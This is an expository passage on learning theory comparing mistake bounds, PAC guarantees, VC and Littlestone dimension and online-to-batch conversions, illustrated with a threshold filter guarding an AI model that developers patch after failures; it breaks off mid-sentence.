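# Worst-case mistake bounds and distributional PAC guarantees for patched AI systems

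## What does each kind of guarantee promise?

In machine learning theory, mistake bounds and PAC guarantees are two kinds of limit on how often a learning system fails. A mistake bound limits the total number of failures, whatever inputs arrive and in whatever order. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits the failure rate on inputs drawn at random from one unchanging source. Both took their standard form in the 1980s, though researchers were already counting mistakes this way earlier. They concern systems far simpler than modern AI models, but they are directly relevant to a common way of making AI systems safer by finding and fixing failures.

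That work runs in a loop. Someone tests the system and finds a counterexample, an input on which the current version behaves wrongly. The developers patch the system, changing it in response to the counterexample, and testing resumes on the new version. People or other models may search for counterexamples on purpose, which is called red-teaming, or an ordinary user may come across one after release. In either case, the developers would like to know what they can conclude about the next input from the system's history of repaired failures.

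Proving a theorem about this loop requires simplifying it. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts with a set of possible inputs, two labels, and an unknown function that gives each input its correct label. A system is a rule for labelling inputs. It fails on an input when its label differs from the correct one, and its failure rate is the probability that it fails on a random input. For a chatbot, the two labels might be "answer" and "refuse". This setup has a real limitation, because it ignores anything that goes wrong within an answer.

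In this example, a filter sits in front of an AI model. Each request has a risk score, a whole number from 1 to N = 2^20 = 1,048,576, and the filter blocks requests that score at or above a threshold. There are N candidate thresholds, and only one is right. The right threshold here is 640,000, so requests that score 640,000 or more are harmful and the rest are harmless, but the developers do not know this number. Kanade's *Mistake-Bounded Learning* covers the same class of rules under "Binary Search", which is the method a good learner will use to find the threshold.

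### A ceiling on the failure rate

The PAC guarantee for a class of rules, with its "there is" and its "for every" in the proper order, reads as follows.

> **There is** a learner and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, **for every** ε and δ between 0 and 1, **every** test distribution Q and **every** right rule in the class, if the learner gets m(ε, δ) independent draws from Q with their correct labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a rule whose failure rate on Q is at most ε.

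The learner and the sample size are chosen before the distribution Q, so nobody can tune them to the inputs that turn up. Q is fixed before any inputs are drawn and does not change afterward. Both the test inputs and the inputs used to measure failure are drawn from Q.

*Understanding Machine Learning* explains that there is always some chance that a random sample consists of the same input over and over, so a PAC guarantee needs δ to account for unrepresentative samples. It also needs ε because even a representative sample is finite and misses some of the finer detail of Q.

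Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the original definition, which differs slightly from the modern one. A single number h served as both parameters. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner had to find a program that missed at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples. The learner also had to run in polynomial time, and the program it found could never label a negative example positive. If "positive" means "block", a Valiant-style filter never blocks a harmless request but may let a few harmful ones through. Developers could build such a filter by setting the threshold at the lowest harmful score in their sample, which can never be below the right threshold. Valiant allowed errors in both directions as an extension, and the modern definition allows them by default.

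When the class is finite, the sample size takes only a few lines to derive. Let the learner return any rule that agrees with every labelled draw, and call a rule bad if its failure rate on Q is above ε. A particular bad rule gets one random input right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets m independent inputs all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with the whole sample is at most N·e^(−εm). This falls to δ or below once

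m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the filter, ln N is about 13.86, and with δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Dividing their sum by ε = 0.001 gives about 16,900 requests. The developers collect that many random requests with correct labels and set the threshold anywhere above the highest harmless score and no higher than the lowest harmful one. For at least 95% of such random draws, the resulting filter fails on at most one in a thousand requests from Q.

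The number of samples needed depends most on the accuracy required. Cutting ε to a tenth multiplies that number by ten, while doubling the number of candidate thresholds adds only about 700 samples and cutting δ to a tenth adds about 2,300. The derivation also overestimates the number needed for thresholds, because it counts a million rules as a million separate chances to go wrong, even though neighbouring thresholds fail on almost the same inputs. The VC dimension, a measure covered in the next section, accounts for that overlap.

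### A ceiling on the number of failures

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, dropped the random sample altogether. In his setting there is no separate training phase. An input arrives, the learner answers, and someone tells the learner whether the answer was correct. Then the next input arrives. The mistake bound reads:

> **There is** a learner and a number M such that, **for every** right rule in the class and **for every** sequence of inputs, of any length and in any order, the learner makes at most M mistakes.

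That guarantee does not involve probability. M is fixed before the sequence is chosen, so it cannot grow as more inputs arrive. An adversary who picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers still cannot force more than M mistakes, at least if the learner does not randomise, because the bound already covers every sequence. In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, Blum explains that the adversary chooses the distribution in PAC learning and the order of the examples under a mistake bound. Kanade cares about the stronger guarantee because, in practice, training examples are not always independent and their distribution may change over time.

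It may seem surprising that any finite M could survive such an opponent. For a finite class, the halving algorithm shows that one does. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that are still consistent with what it has seen, and gives each new input the label that the majority of those rules would give. When that label turns out to be wrong, the majority was wrong, and at least half the list goes. The right rule never leaves the list. After M mistakes, then, the list has at most N/2^M rules on it and at least one, so

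1 ≤ N / 2^M, and therefore M ≤ log₂ N.

For the filter that makes 20 mistakes, ever. Littlestone also showed that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer on this class.

With thresholds, the list is an interval, and taking the majority means setting the threshold in the middle of it. The threshold starts at 524,288. The filter first fails by blocking a harmless request with a score of 600,000, so the right threshold is above 600,000. The remaining candidates run from 600,001 to 1,048,576, and the patch moves the threshold to 824,288. Next, the filter lets through a harmful request with a score of 700,000. The candidates now run from 600,001 to 700,000, and the patch moves the threshold to 650,000. Two failures have cut the number of candidates from about a million to 100,000. Since log₂ 100,000 is about 16.6, at most 16 more failures can follow.

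Littlestone points out that the proof still works, with the same bound, if the learner updates its list only after mistakes. This matters for patching because developers often hear about an answer only when it was wrong.

The developers cannot patch the filter in just any way. Suppose it starts at threshold 1, blocking everything, and after each wrongly blocked request the developers raise the threshold by the least amount that fixes the complaint. Every version is consistent with all the evidence so far. But if the right threshold is 1,048,576 and harmless requests arrive with scores 1, 2, 3 and so on, the filter blocks each one in turn and makes 1,048,575 mistakes. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that a learner who always picks some consistent rule makes at most N − 1 mistakes, the number reached in this example, compared with at most log₂ N for halving. Patching only the exact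 input that failed, by putting its score on a list of exceptions, is no better. Kanade mentions this kind of memorisation as the trivial way to get a mistake bound, which equals the number of possible inputs.

The PAC guarantee is less strict here. It holds for any consistent threshold, including the one that the smallest possible patch would produce. It does not hold for a list of exceptions, because a filter with an arbitrary list attached is no longer a threshold rule and the count of N candidates no longer covers it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an extreme example, a predictor that repeats the recorded label for every input in its sample and answers 0 everywhere else. It makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong half the time on fresh inputs. So a patch helps under either guarantee only if it generalizes to inputs that nobody has tried yet, and the class of rules justifies that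 generalization.

### What the guarantees leave open

A mistake bound of twenty allows twenty failures in total, however long the system runs. At a million requests a day, a filter that only just meets a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.001 would fail about a thousand times a day, and nothing in the guarantee requires it to improve. But the mistake bound does not restrict when its twenty failures happen, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to release a system.

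Littlestone writes that, because the opponent has so much freedom, "we cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes". The opponent could repeat one easy input for any length of time before moving on to inputs that the learner cannot yet handle. Suppose that every request to the filter for a year has a score of 950,000. The original threshold of 524,288 correctly blocks them all, so the developers see no mistakes that year, but the filter could still make as many mistakes afterwards as it could have on the first day. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Online Learning*, concludes more generally that in this model one can claim nothing about how well the current rule generalises.

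For the same reason, a mistake bound guarantees little about any particular version of the filter. After seven failures, at most 13 more can occur, but the actual number could be anything from zero to 13. The count alone proves the filter right only after 20 failures, when just one candidate is left.

A PAC guarantee does apply to a particular version, the one that the learner outputs at the end, but that version can still fail on inputs that are rare under Q. Suppose that scores from 640,000 to 699,999 make up one request in 10,000 in testing, and that the developers have settled on a threshold of 700,000. The filter lets through every harmful request in that band, yet its failure rate on Q is only 0.0001, a tenth of what the guarantee allows. The test sample may not reveal the problem, since the chance that 16,859 random requests include none from the band is a little under one in five.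 The guarantee still holds even if a user sends only requests from the band and the filter fails every time.

Valiant regarded this as a feature. He required the learner to agree with the teacher only on an overwhelming fraction of "natural" inputs, and called behaviour on unnatural ones irrelevant. He even suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. That seems reasonable for his example of a robot learning to recognise elephants, but it is much harder to accept for a filter, because the people most interested in getting past it have a strong incentive to send requests that are unnatural in his sense.

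### What both guarantees assume

Both derivations rest on the same three assumptions.

- **The realisable case.** Some rule in the class is right on every input, so one of the 1,048,576 thresholds makes no errors at all.
- **Correct labels.** Whoever judges the filter's answers never mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse.
- **A fixed target.** The right threshold stays where it is while the developers look for it.

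The realisable case is probably the hardest of these to believe. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's running example is a learner who predicts from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good, and they concede that two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different. Likewise, one of two requests with the same risk score may be harmless and the other harmful, in which case no threshold on the score classifies both correctly.

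When no rule in the class is perfect, PAC learning offers a weaker guarantee, the agnostic version, in which the learner's failure rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. If the best threshold is wrong on 2% of requests, the developers can still aim for 2.1%. They will need more samples than the formula above gives, since its proof relies on discarding every rule that errs even once. The mistake bound, however, no longer holds, because an opponent who is free to choose the labels can keep sending the same request and declare every answer wrong, so the number of failures has no limit.

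Researchers instead count regret, which is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best rule in hindsight. Krishnamurthy considers a class of only two rules, which for the filter would be "always block" and "always allow". Over T rounds, an opponent can make any deterministic learner get every round wrong, while one of the two rules makes at most T/2 mistakes, so the learner's regret is at least T/2. The learner has to randomise to do better. Even a small regret doesn't limit the number of mistakes if the best rule itself keeps making them.

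One could try to satisfy the realisability assumption by enlarging the class until it surely contains a correct rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors expressible as C++ programs of at most 10^9 bits, and call the restriction reasonably mild. This class is finite, so both bounds apply. The halving bound is about a billion mistakes, and the PAC sample size at ε = 0.001 is roughly 690 billion labelled examples.

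## How much harder is an arbitrary order of inputs than a random one?

The Valiant-style filter, which sets its threshold at the lowest score of any harmful request seen so far, can also learn while in use. It starts by blocking nothing, and each time it lets a harmful request through, the developers lower the threshold to that request's score.

Suppose the right threshold is 48,577, which makes exactly a million scores harmful, and the requests consist of each harmful score once. In random order, the filter fails at step t only if the new score is the lowest of the first t. Each of those t scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of failure is 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000,000 gives about 14 failures, about half of them in the first thousand requests.

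When the scores arrive in descending order, each is lower than all the scores before it, so the filter fails a million times. The requests, the right threshold and the patching method are the same as before.

The bisecting filter, which sets its threshold in the middle of the remaining candidates, makes few mistakes in either order. If it moves its threshold only after mistakes, it makes four on the descending sequence, at scores 524,287, 262,143, 131,071 and 65,535, and at most 20 on any sequence. So a bad method of patching can look good while the inputs arrive in random order. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* that anyone who controls the order can shuffle the inputs. Developers can do that with a fixed collection of test cases, but not with the requests that users send after release.

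### VC dimension

The number of random samples needed to learn a class of rules depends on how freely its rules can label a set of inputs. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning the two labels to them, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

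Thresholds have VC dimension 1. Some thresholds block a score of 500,000 and others allow it, so the class shatters that score. But no threshold blocks 400,000 and allows 500,000, so thresholds can produce only three of the four labelings of this pair. The same is true of every other pair, so the class shatters no pair of scores.

This lack of freedom is why the earlier sample size of 16,900 was too high. Blum uses a more direct argument for a related class, and it carries over to the filter that takes the lowest harmful score in its sample as its threshold. Start at the right threshold and go up through the scores until the stretch covered has probability at least ε under Q. If even one sampled request falls in that stretch, the filter's threshold lies there too, and the scores it gets wrong have total probability below ε. The filter can therefore miss its target only if all m requests fall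 outside the stretch. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^m, which falls to δ or below once

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, about 3,000 requests are enough. The number of candidate thresholds does not appear in the formula, so a finer grid of scores costs nothing. (A learner that may choose any consistent threshold can err on either side of the right one and needs about 3,700.)

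Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved a general version of the 1/t failure rate in 1994, and *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) restates it. For any class of VC dimension d, there is a learner whose average error is at most d/t when each of t inputs is held out in turn and the learner trains on the rest. In a random order, the latest input is equally likely to be any of the t, so the learner fails on it with probability at most d/t. Over T inputs, the expected number of failures therefore grows at most in proportion to d·ln T.

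A shuffled list differs slightly from independent draws. Bernasconi and colleagues construct an algorithm that keeps making a poor choice until some value appears twice. With T equally likely values, independent draws produce a repeat after roughly √T steps, but a shuffled list of distinct values never does, so the algorithm keeps incurring losses to the end. The example is rather artificial, and they prove that the VC dimension determines which classes are learnable in random order, as it does for independent draws.

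### Littlestone dimension

When an opponent chooses the order, the VC dimension no longer determines how many mistakes the opponent can force. The class of 1,048,576 rules that each mark exactly one score as harmful has VC dimension 1 and the same number of rules as the class of thresholds, which also has VC dimension 1. An opponent can force 20 mistakes with thresholds but only one with this class, because a learner can answer "harmless" until it is wrong, and that mistake reveals the right rule.

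The Littlestone dimension captures the difference between an arbitrary order and a random one. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) defines it with a mistake tree. Each branching point of the tree holds an input, and the two branches below it stand for the two possible correct labels. A class of rules shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, among trees whose paths all have the same length.

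With eight candidate thresholds, the tree looks like this. A left branch means the score is harmful, and a right branch means it is harmless. The bottom row shows the threshold that fits each path.

```
                   score 4
               /             \
         score 2             score 6
         /     \             /     \
    score 1   score 3   score 5   score 7
     /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
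    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
```

The opponent works down the tree, starting with a request that scores 4. If the filter allows the request, the opponent declares it harmful and goes left to score 2. If the filter blocks it, the opponent declares it harmless and goes right to score 6. The opponent does the same at each score it reaches, so the filter is wrong every time. After three rounds, one threshold still agrees with everything the opponent has declared. With 2^20 thresholds, the opponent starts at 524,288 and can force a mistake in each of 20 rounds.

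Letting the opponent settle the right threshold during the game gives it no extra power against a deterministic learner whose program it knows. The opponent could simulate the whole exchange beforehand, note which threshold survives, and fix both the threshold and the sequence before sending anything. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that a sequence fixed in advance but hidden from the learner is no easier than one the opponent makes up as it goes. A learner that randomises its answers can at best halve its expected number of mistakes.

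The tree also gives an upper limit on mistakes. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm splits the surviving rules into those that label the new input harmful and those that label it harmless, then predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the surviving rules together have dimension d, the two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their shattered trees under the new input would make a shattered tree of depth d + 1. A mistake leaves only the group the algorithm didn't choose, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. The number of mistakes therefore never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, which makes that dimension the exact optimum for deterministic learners. The algorithm is hard to run, though, since even approximating the dimension within a constant factor is computationally intractable, as *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM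 Oracle Calls* (2025) notes.

For every class, the VC dimension is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is at most log₂ of the number of rules. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, while their Littlestone dimension equals log₂ of the number of rules, rounded down. The table uses ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

| Candidate thresholds | Random samples, counting every rule | Random samples, direct argument | Mistakes an opponent can force |
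|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 9,900 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 2^20 | 16,900 | 3,000 | 20 |
| 2^40 | 30,700 | 3,000 | 40 |
| Every number from 0 to 1 | No finite number | 3,000 | No limit |

In the last row, the opponent can always find another score between the highest one it has declared harmless and the lowest one it has declared harmful. Livni and Singla (2026), in *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview*, describe this as a game of binary search that never has to end. One of the simplest classes to learn from random samples therefore has no mistake bound.

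This probably shouldn't worry the developers of an actual filter much if it uses a single threshold. A computer stores a score between 0 and 1 with limited precision, and the usual 32-bit format has about a billion values in that range, so an opponent could force about 30 mistakes. Slightly richer rules are still manageable. If the filter blocks a band of scores with a lower and an upper limit, its VC dimension is 2. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) proves an exact formula for the Littlestone dimension of such rules, which is 38 for 2^20 scores. The paper also shows that the obvious method, which waits for a first harmful score and then bisects towards each limit, is not always optimal. For about half of all grid sizes below 100,000, an opponent can force it to make one more mistake than the optimal method would.

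Neural networks are a much harder case. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) considers networks whose units output only a sign, and shows that for some networks and input sequences, every learner makes a number of mistakes exponential in the number of input dimensions. A finite bound is possible if all inputs lie at least a fixed distance from the decision boundary of every unit in the first layer. This condition rules out the inputs most useful to an opponent who bisects, which are those right next to the boundary. Whether real inputs keep this distance is an empirical question, and people trying to get past a filter have good reason to look for inputs that don't.

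### When computing time is limited

Suppose that inputs are strings of n bits and that we count only samples and mistakes, with no limit on the learner's computing time. A standard counting lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d then has at most about 2^(nd) rules, so the halving algorithm makes at most about n × d mistakes. The filter's scores take 20 bits and thresholds have VC dimension 1, so the 20 mistakes match this bound. Blum explains that, in this setting, the same classes are learnable whether inputs arrive in a random or an arbitrary order. If the number of random samples that a class needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so does its best mistake bound.

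However, halving has to keep track of an enormous list of rules. Blum showed that a fast algorithm cannot always replace it if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

His construction resembles the filter that fails a million times in descending order. It is an exponentially long sequence of labeled strings. Given any one string, a fast program can compute the label of any later string, however far along, but no fast program can predict the label of an earlier string noticeably better than by guessing. Blum builds a binary tree from a secret random seed, using a pseudorandom generator to produce the two children of each node, and places the labels at the bottom. Each string contains just enough of the tree to regenerate everything to its right and nothing to its left. Each seed gives a different rule.

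A learner with random samples only has to keep the earliest string it has received. After m samples, about m/(m + 1) of the distribution should lie on the later, easy side of that string, and the required sample size is again ln(1/δ)/ε. But an opponent can present the strings from last to first. Every new string then lies on the hard side of all those already shown, and a fast learner gets nearly half of them wrong. The opponent won't run out of strings, because with inputs of 10,000 bits the sequence has 2^100 of them.

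Blum also lets the learner ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses, but this doesn't help. To learn anything useful from such a question, the learner would have to produce an earlier string that it had not yet received, which would break the generator.

The theorem rules out any general, fast way of turning a learner for random samples into one with a reasonable mistake bound. It is weaker evidence about the classes that people actually use. Blum calls his class "very non-natural", and at the time every natural class with a fast learner for random samples also had a fast one with a mistake bound, though the second was sometimes found later and more complicated. According to *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024), Bun extended the result in 2020 to learners that only have to keep their regret low, so the gap doesn't depend on requiring a fixed limit on mistakes.

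### When the learner knows the inputs in advance

When an opponent picks the inputs, the learner doesn't know which inputs are coming or what their correct labels are. *Online Learning versus Offline Learning* (Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1997) describes an offline model in which the opponent chooses the whole sequence of inputs at the start and the learner sees it. The opponent still chooses each label after the learner has answered, as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels.

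On the descending sequence, a learner with this notice can rely on the scores only going down. It can block every request until one turns out to be harmless, and allow everything after that. It makes at most one mistake, whereas the filter that tracked the lowest harmful score made a million.

But the opponent can choose a harder sequence. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) describes one that lists the scores in the mistake tree row by row, which for eight thresholds gives 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. The labels so far always leave exactly one score in the next row undecided, and the opponent can make the learner fail on it. This forces one mistake per row, or 20 for the full filter, so knowing every request in advance does not reduce this filter's worst-case number of mistakes.

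Notice helps far more when scores can take any value between 0 and 1. A million known scores cut that range into a million and one pieces, and two thresholds in the same piece label all the known scores identically. Only a million and one rules are left to tell apart, and halving does so with at most 19 mistakes. Without notice, the opponent could force a mistake on every request. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for n known inputs, the optimal number of mistakes can grow in only three ways:

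- It equals n if the VC dimension is infinite.
- It grows as log n if the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite.
- It stays below a constant if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

How far advance notice of the inputs can reduce mistakes was an open problem for almost thirty years. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour had found classes of Littlestone dimension d for which notice cuts the number of mistakes from d to two-thirds of d, and had proved that it can never cut the number below the order of √(log d). Chase and colleagues closed the gap in 2025 by proving that the number is always at least of the order of √d and that some classes attain this bound. If d is 10,000, notice might reduce 10,000 mistakes to something of the order of 100.

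The classes that attain √d show how advance notice of the inputs helps the learner. They contain many inputs that are almost always harmless but whose labels together identify the right rule. The learner can answer "harmless" to these, rarely be wrong, and gain information before the difficult inputs arrive. An opponent who chooses each input as the sequence unfolds would leave out the informative ones, but one who must commit to the sequence in advance does not yet know which inputs it will need, so it has to include many that help the learner.

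Developers rarely have a full list of future requests, but they may have a sample. Livni and Singla study an opponent who fixes the entire labelled sequence and must reveal a random fraction p of it before the learner starts. The remaining inputs still arrive in the opponent's order. For a class of VC dimension d and a sequence of T inputs, the best learner makes, in expectation, on the order of d/p + √(dT) more mistakes than the best rule in the class. This excess does not depend on the Littlestone dimension.

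For thresholds on the continuum, a preview of 1,000 requests out of a million reduces this excess to the order of a thousand. The learner doesn't need the labels of the previewed requests, but it must keep learning from its mistakes. If developers trained a filter once on a labelled preview and never patched it again, the corresponding guarantee would be about thirty times weaker, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result assumes that the opponent fixed the sequence beforehand, so it does not cover users who choose their next request after seeing how the filter handled the last one.

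## How does a mistake bound become a guarantee over random inputs?

The bisecting filter fails at most 20 times on any sequence of requests, but that bound guarantees little about the version in use at any given time. To get a stronger guarantee about a particular version, the developers need random inputs. An *online-to-batch conversion* takes a learner with a mistake bound, runs it on independent draws from the test distribution Q, and then picks one of its versions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen version's failure rate on Q is at most ε.

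Any class with a finite mistake bound also has a PAC guarantee over random inputs. The converse is false, because thresholds on the real line can be PAC learned but have no finite mistake bound. The known methods for converting a mistake bound into a PAC guarantee differ mainly in which version of the patched system they pick.

### Patching only after failures

A *conservative learner* changes its rule only after a mistake. A learner that also adjusted after correct answers could produce a new version with every request, and then no version would be tested more than once. Kanade proves that any learner with mistake bound M can be made conservative without increasing the bound. The conversion discards every request that the learner's current version answers correctly and passes on only the failures. The learner then errs on every request it processes. Since M bounds its mistakes on any sequence,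 it processes at most M requests.

A conservative version of the bisecting filter doesn't use information from its correct answers. For example, when it rightly blocks a request that scores 700,000, the developers could infer that the right threshold is no higher than 700,000, but the filter ignores this.

### Shipping the first long survivor

The simplest conversion counts the correct answers since the last patch and ships the first version whose count reaches

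s = (1/ε) · ln(M/δ).

With M = 20, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, s is about 5,992. Each failure prompts a patch and resets the count to zero. If the filter fails 20 times, the developers can ship the next version untested, because the mistake bound rules out another failure.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a version's failure rate on Q is above ε. It answers s independent requests correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^s, which is no more than e^(−εs) = δ/M. At most M versions can be faulty, so the chance that any faulty version with a failure rate above ε survives its run is at most M × δ/M = δ. The cost is also easy to bound. Each version that fails uses at most s requests, so the whole process takes at most

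M · s = (M/ε) · ln(M/δ),

or about 120,000 random requests for the filter.

This total is pessimistic because it assumes that all 20 faulty versions survive almost 6,000 requests and then fail. If each had a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand, it would last about 1,000 requests on average, and the whole process would take about 20,000. Gretta and Price turn this observation into a theorem in *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning*. They credit the method itself to Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant (1987) and note that graduate courses usually teach it.

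Gretta and Price separate the versions by failure rate. A version that fails on more than ε/20 of requests should fail within about 20/ε draws, far fewer than s when M is large. A version with a lower failure rate may last much longer, but it also has a reasonable chance of completing its run and ending the process, so the learner is unlikely to go through many such versions. Unless δ is extremely small, the method therefore needs only on the order of M/ε draws, without the logarithm. They also prove that their analysis is tight. When δ is below about e^(−M), some learners need the original, larger number of draws.

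### Comparing all the versions at the end

Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, had already avoided the logarithm for every δ. His method stores each version the learner uses and compares them all in a later testing phase.

The first phase takes on the order of M/ε random requests, after which at least one stored version should have a failure rate of at most ε/2. If every version had a higher rate, 4M/ε requests would produce more than 2M failures on average, but the learner cannot make more than M. In the second phase, every stored version answers the same fresh set of on the order of (1/ε) ln(M/δ) requests, and the developers ship the one with the fewest failures. Gretta and Price give the total as on the order of (M + ln(1/δ))/ε requests.

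Littlestone's method mainly reduces the number of extra requests needed for higher confidence. Under the longest-survivor rule, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 lengthens each of the 20 runs by about 2,300 requests, which adds about 46,000 to the worst-case total. Littlestone's method adds requests for the extra confidence only once, not in every run. But his rate omits constant factors, which could well cancel the saving when the mistake bound is as small as 20.

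The methods also differ in how much the developers must store. The longest-survivor rule needs only the current version and a counter, while Littlestone's needs up to M stored versions. Gretta and Price describe a variant that draws the second-phase requests in advance and judges each version as it appears, so the developers need to keep only the test set and the best version so far. The difference is negligible for a filter that consists of a single number, but storing every version of a large model takes more space.

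### A rule described by its failures

A conservative learner's current rule depends only on its starting version and its failures so far, in order. The two failures at 600,000 and 700,000, for example, are enough to recover the threshold of 650,000. So however large the sample is, at most M of its requests are needed to reconstruct the rule, and the rest can be used to test it.

The theorem that makes use of this applies to a particular version. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, describe the procedure. The learner goes through a fixed sample in order, then goes through it again, and stops only after a complete pass without a mistake. M limits the mistakes on every sequence, including one that repeats itself, so the filter needs at most 21 passes. The result is the version that passed the clean pass. This can differ from the version at the end of the first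 pass, as a sample of two requests shows:

1. The first request scores 700,000. The starting threshold of 524,288 correctly blocks it, so nothing changes.
2. The second scores 600,000. The filter wrongly blocks it, and the patch moves the threshold to 824,288.
3. On the second pass, the filter lets the request at 700,000 through, although the starting version had blocked it. The patch moves the threshold to 650,000, which is right on both requests.

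The version that completes a clean pass over m random requests has an expected failure rate of at most M/(m + 1). To see why, suppose we draw m + 1 requests and set one aside at random. If the learner would not have failed on that request when run on the full set, leaving it out doesn't change the final rule, which is right on all m + 1 requests. The rule can therefore be wrong on the request set aside only if that request is among the learner's failures on the full set, and at most M of the m + 1 requests are.

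A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ is harder to obtain. The older approach considers every possible description, meaning every choice of up to M of the m examples. There are roughly m^M of these, so each possible mistake adds a term of ln m, and the filter would need about 250,000 requests. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, removed that logarithm for *stable* descriptions, which stay the same when an example outside them is deleted. The set of examples on which a conservative learner fails is stable in this sense.

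For the filter, the proof cuts the sample into 40 blocks of equal size. The failures number at most 20, so some 20 of the blocks contain them all. Running the learner on only those 20 blocks gives the same final rule, because the other blocks contain no request that ever caused a patch. The other 20 blocks are then an independent test, and the rule passes it without an error. In general there are 2M blocks and fewer than 4^M ways to choose half of them, so each possible mistake adds only ln 4 instead of ln m. With probability at least 1 − δ,

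failure rate ≤ 2 · (M ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2M).

The filter needs about 61,500 random requests to bring this below 0.001, roughly half as many as the longest-survivor rule needs in the worst case. But the developers have to keep the whole sample and run each new version on it.

Hanneke and Kontorovich extend the result to cases where M is unknown in advance. Their bound instead uses the number of mistakes the learner actually made before its clean pass, and its logarithmic term is slightly larger. If the filter needed seven patches on a sample of 34,000 requests, its failure rate is at most about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. They assume that the learner eventually completes a clean pass, but they don't assume a finite mistake bound or a perfect rule.

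Thresholds don't need these conversions. The version that completes the clean pass is a threshold consistent with the whole sample, and the previous section showed directly that about 3,700 requests are enough for any such threshold. The conversions are most useful when a learner has a good mistake bound but its class of rules has a large VC dimension. One example is the Perceptron, an algorithm from 1958 that classifies inputs by a weighted sum of their features and changes the weights after each mistake. If the inputs lie within distance r of the origin, and some linear boundary classifies all the inputs correctly and is at least γ away from each of them, the Perceptron makes at most (r² + 1)/γ² mistakes. With r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 200 for any number of features. The VC dimension of linear rules grows with the number of features, but the guarantee from the conversion stays the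 same because it depends on the mistake bound instead.

### Picking a version at random

Developers can also ship the version in use at a randomly chosen moment in the run. *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2004) developed the general theory of converting guarantees for arbitrary sequences into guarantees for random data. The theory also covers learners whose only guarantee is low regret, so no rule in the class has to be perfect.

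*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) restates the classical argument in one line. Over m random requests,

expected failure rate of the picked version − failure rate of the best rule = expected regret / m.

Each version answers its next request before learning from it, so its chance of a mistake on that request equals its failure rate on Q. The average failure rate over the run therefore matches the expected number of mistakes per request. Regret over m requests typically grows like √m, so the excess failure rate shrinks like 1/√m. Ignoring constants, reducing the excess to 0.001 takes about a million requests.

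When a perfect rule exists, regret equals the number of mistakes, and the expected failure rate is at most M/m. For the filter, this rate is at most 0.001 after 20,000 requests. But the chosen version may be worse than average. To be 95% sure of the same rate using only this average, the developers would need M/(εδ) = 400,000 requests. They must also pick a random request and use the version that was running then, rather than pick a random version. A version that lasted for 10,000 requests is then 10,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that failed on its first.

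The conversion doesn't always give the best possible guarantee. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) reports that converting its online method adds a factor of log n to the error bound for n random examples, and that earlier work had proved this factor unnecessary.

### When the latest version is safe to ship

Developers usually ship the latest version, but the conversions so far don't justify this without a further check. Suppose that one request in 10,000 scores 600,000 and all the others score 700,000. The starting threshold of 524,288 fails only on the rare request. Patching that failure moves the threshold to 824,288, and the new version lets through every request at 700,000. If the developers release it straight after the fix, the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9,999 in 10,000. The next request would have exposed the problem. Even so, the mistake bound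 of 20 holds throughout.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning*, prove a lemma that does cover the latest version. It applies to learners that make at most M mistakes and whose *error set*, the set of inputs on which the current version fails, only ever shrinks. A patch may correct wrong answers but may never break a right one. If the learner has processed m random inputs, the latest version has a failure rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

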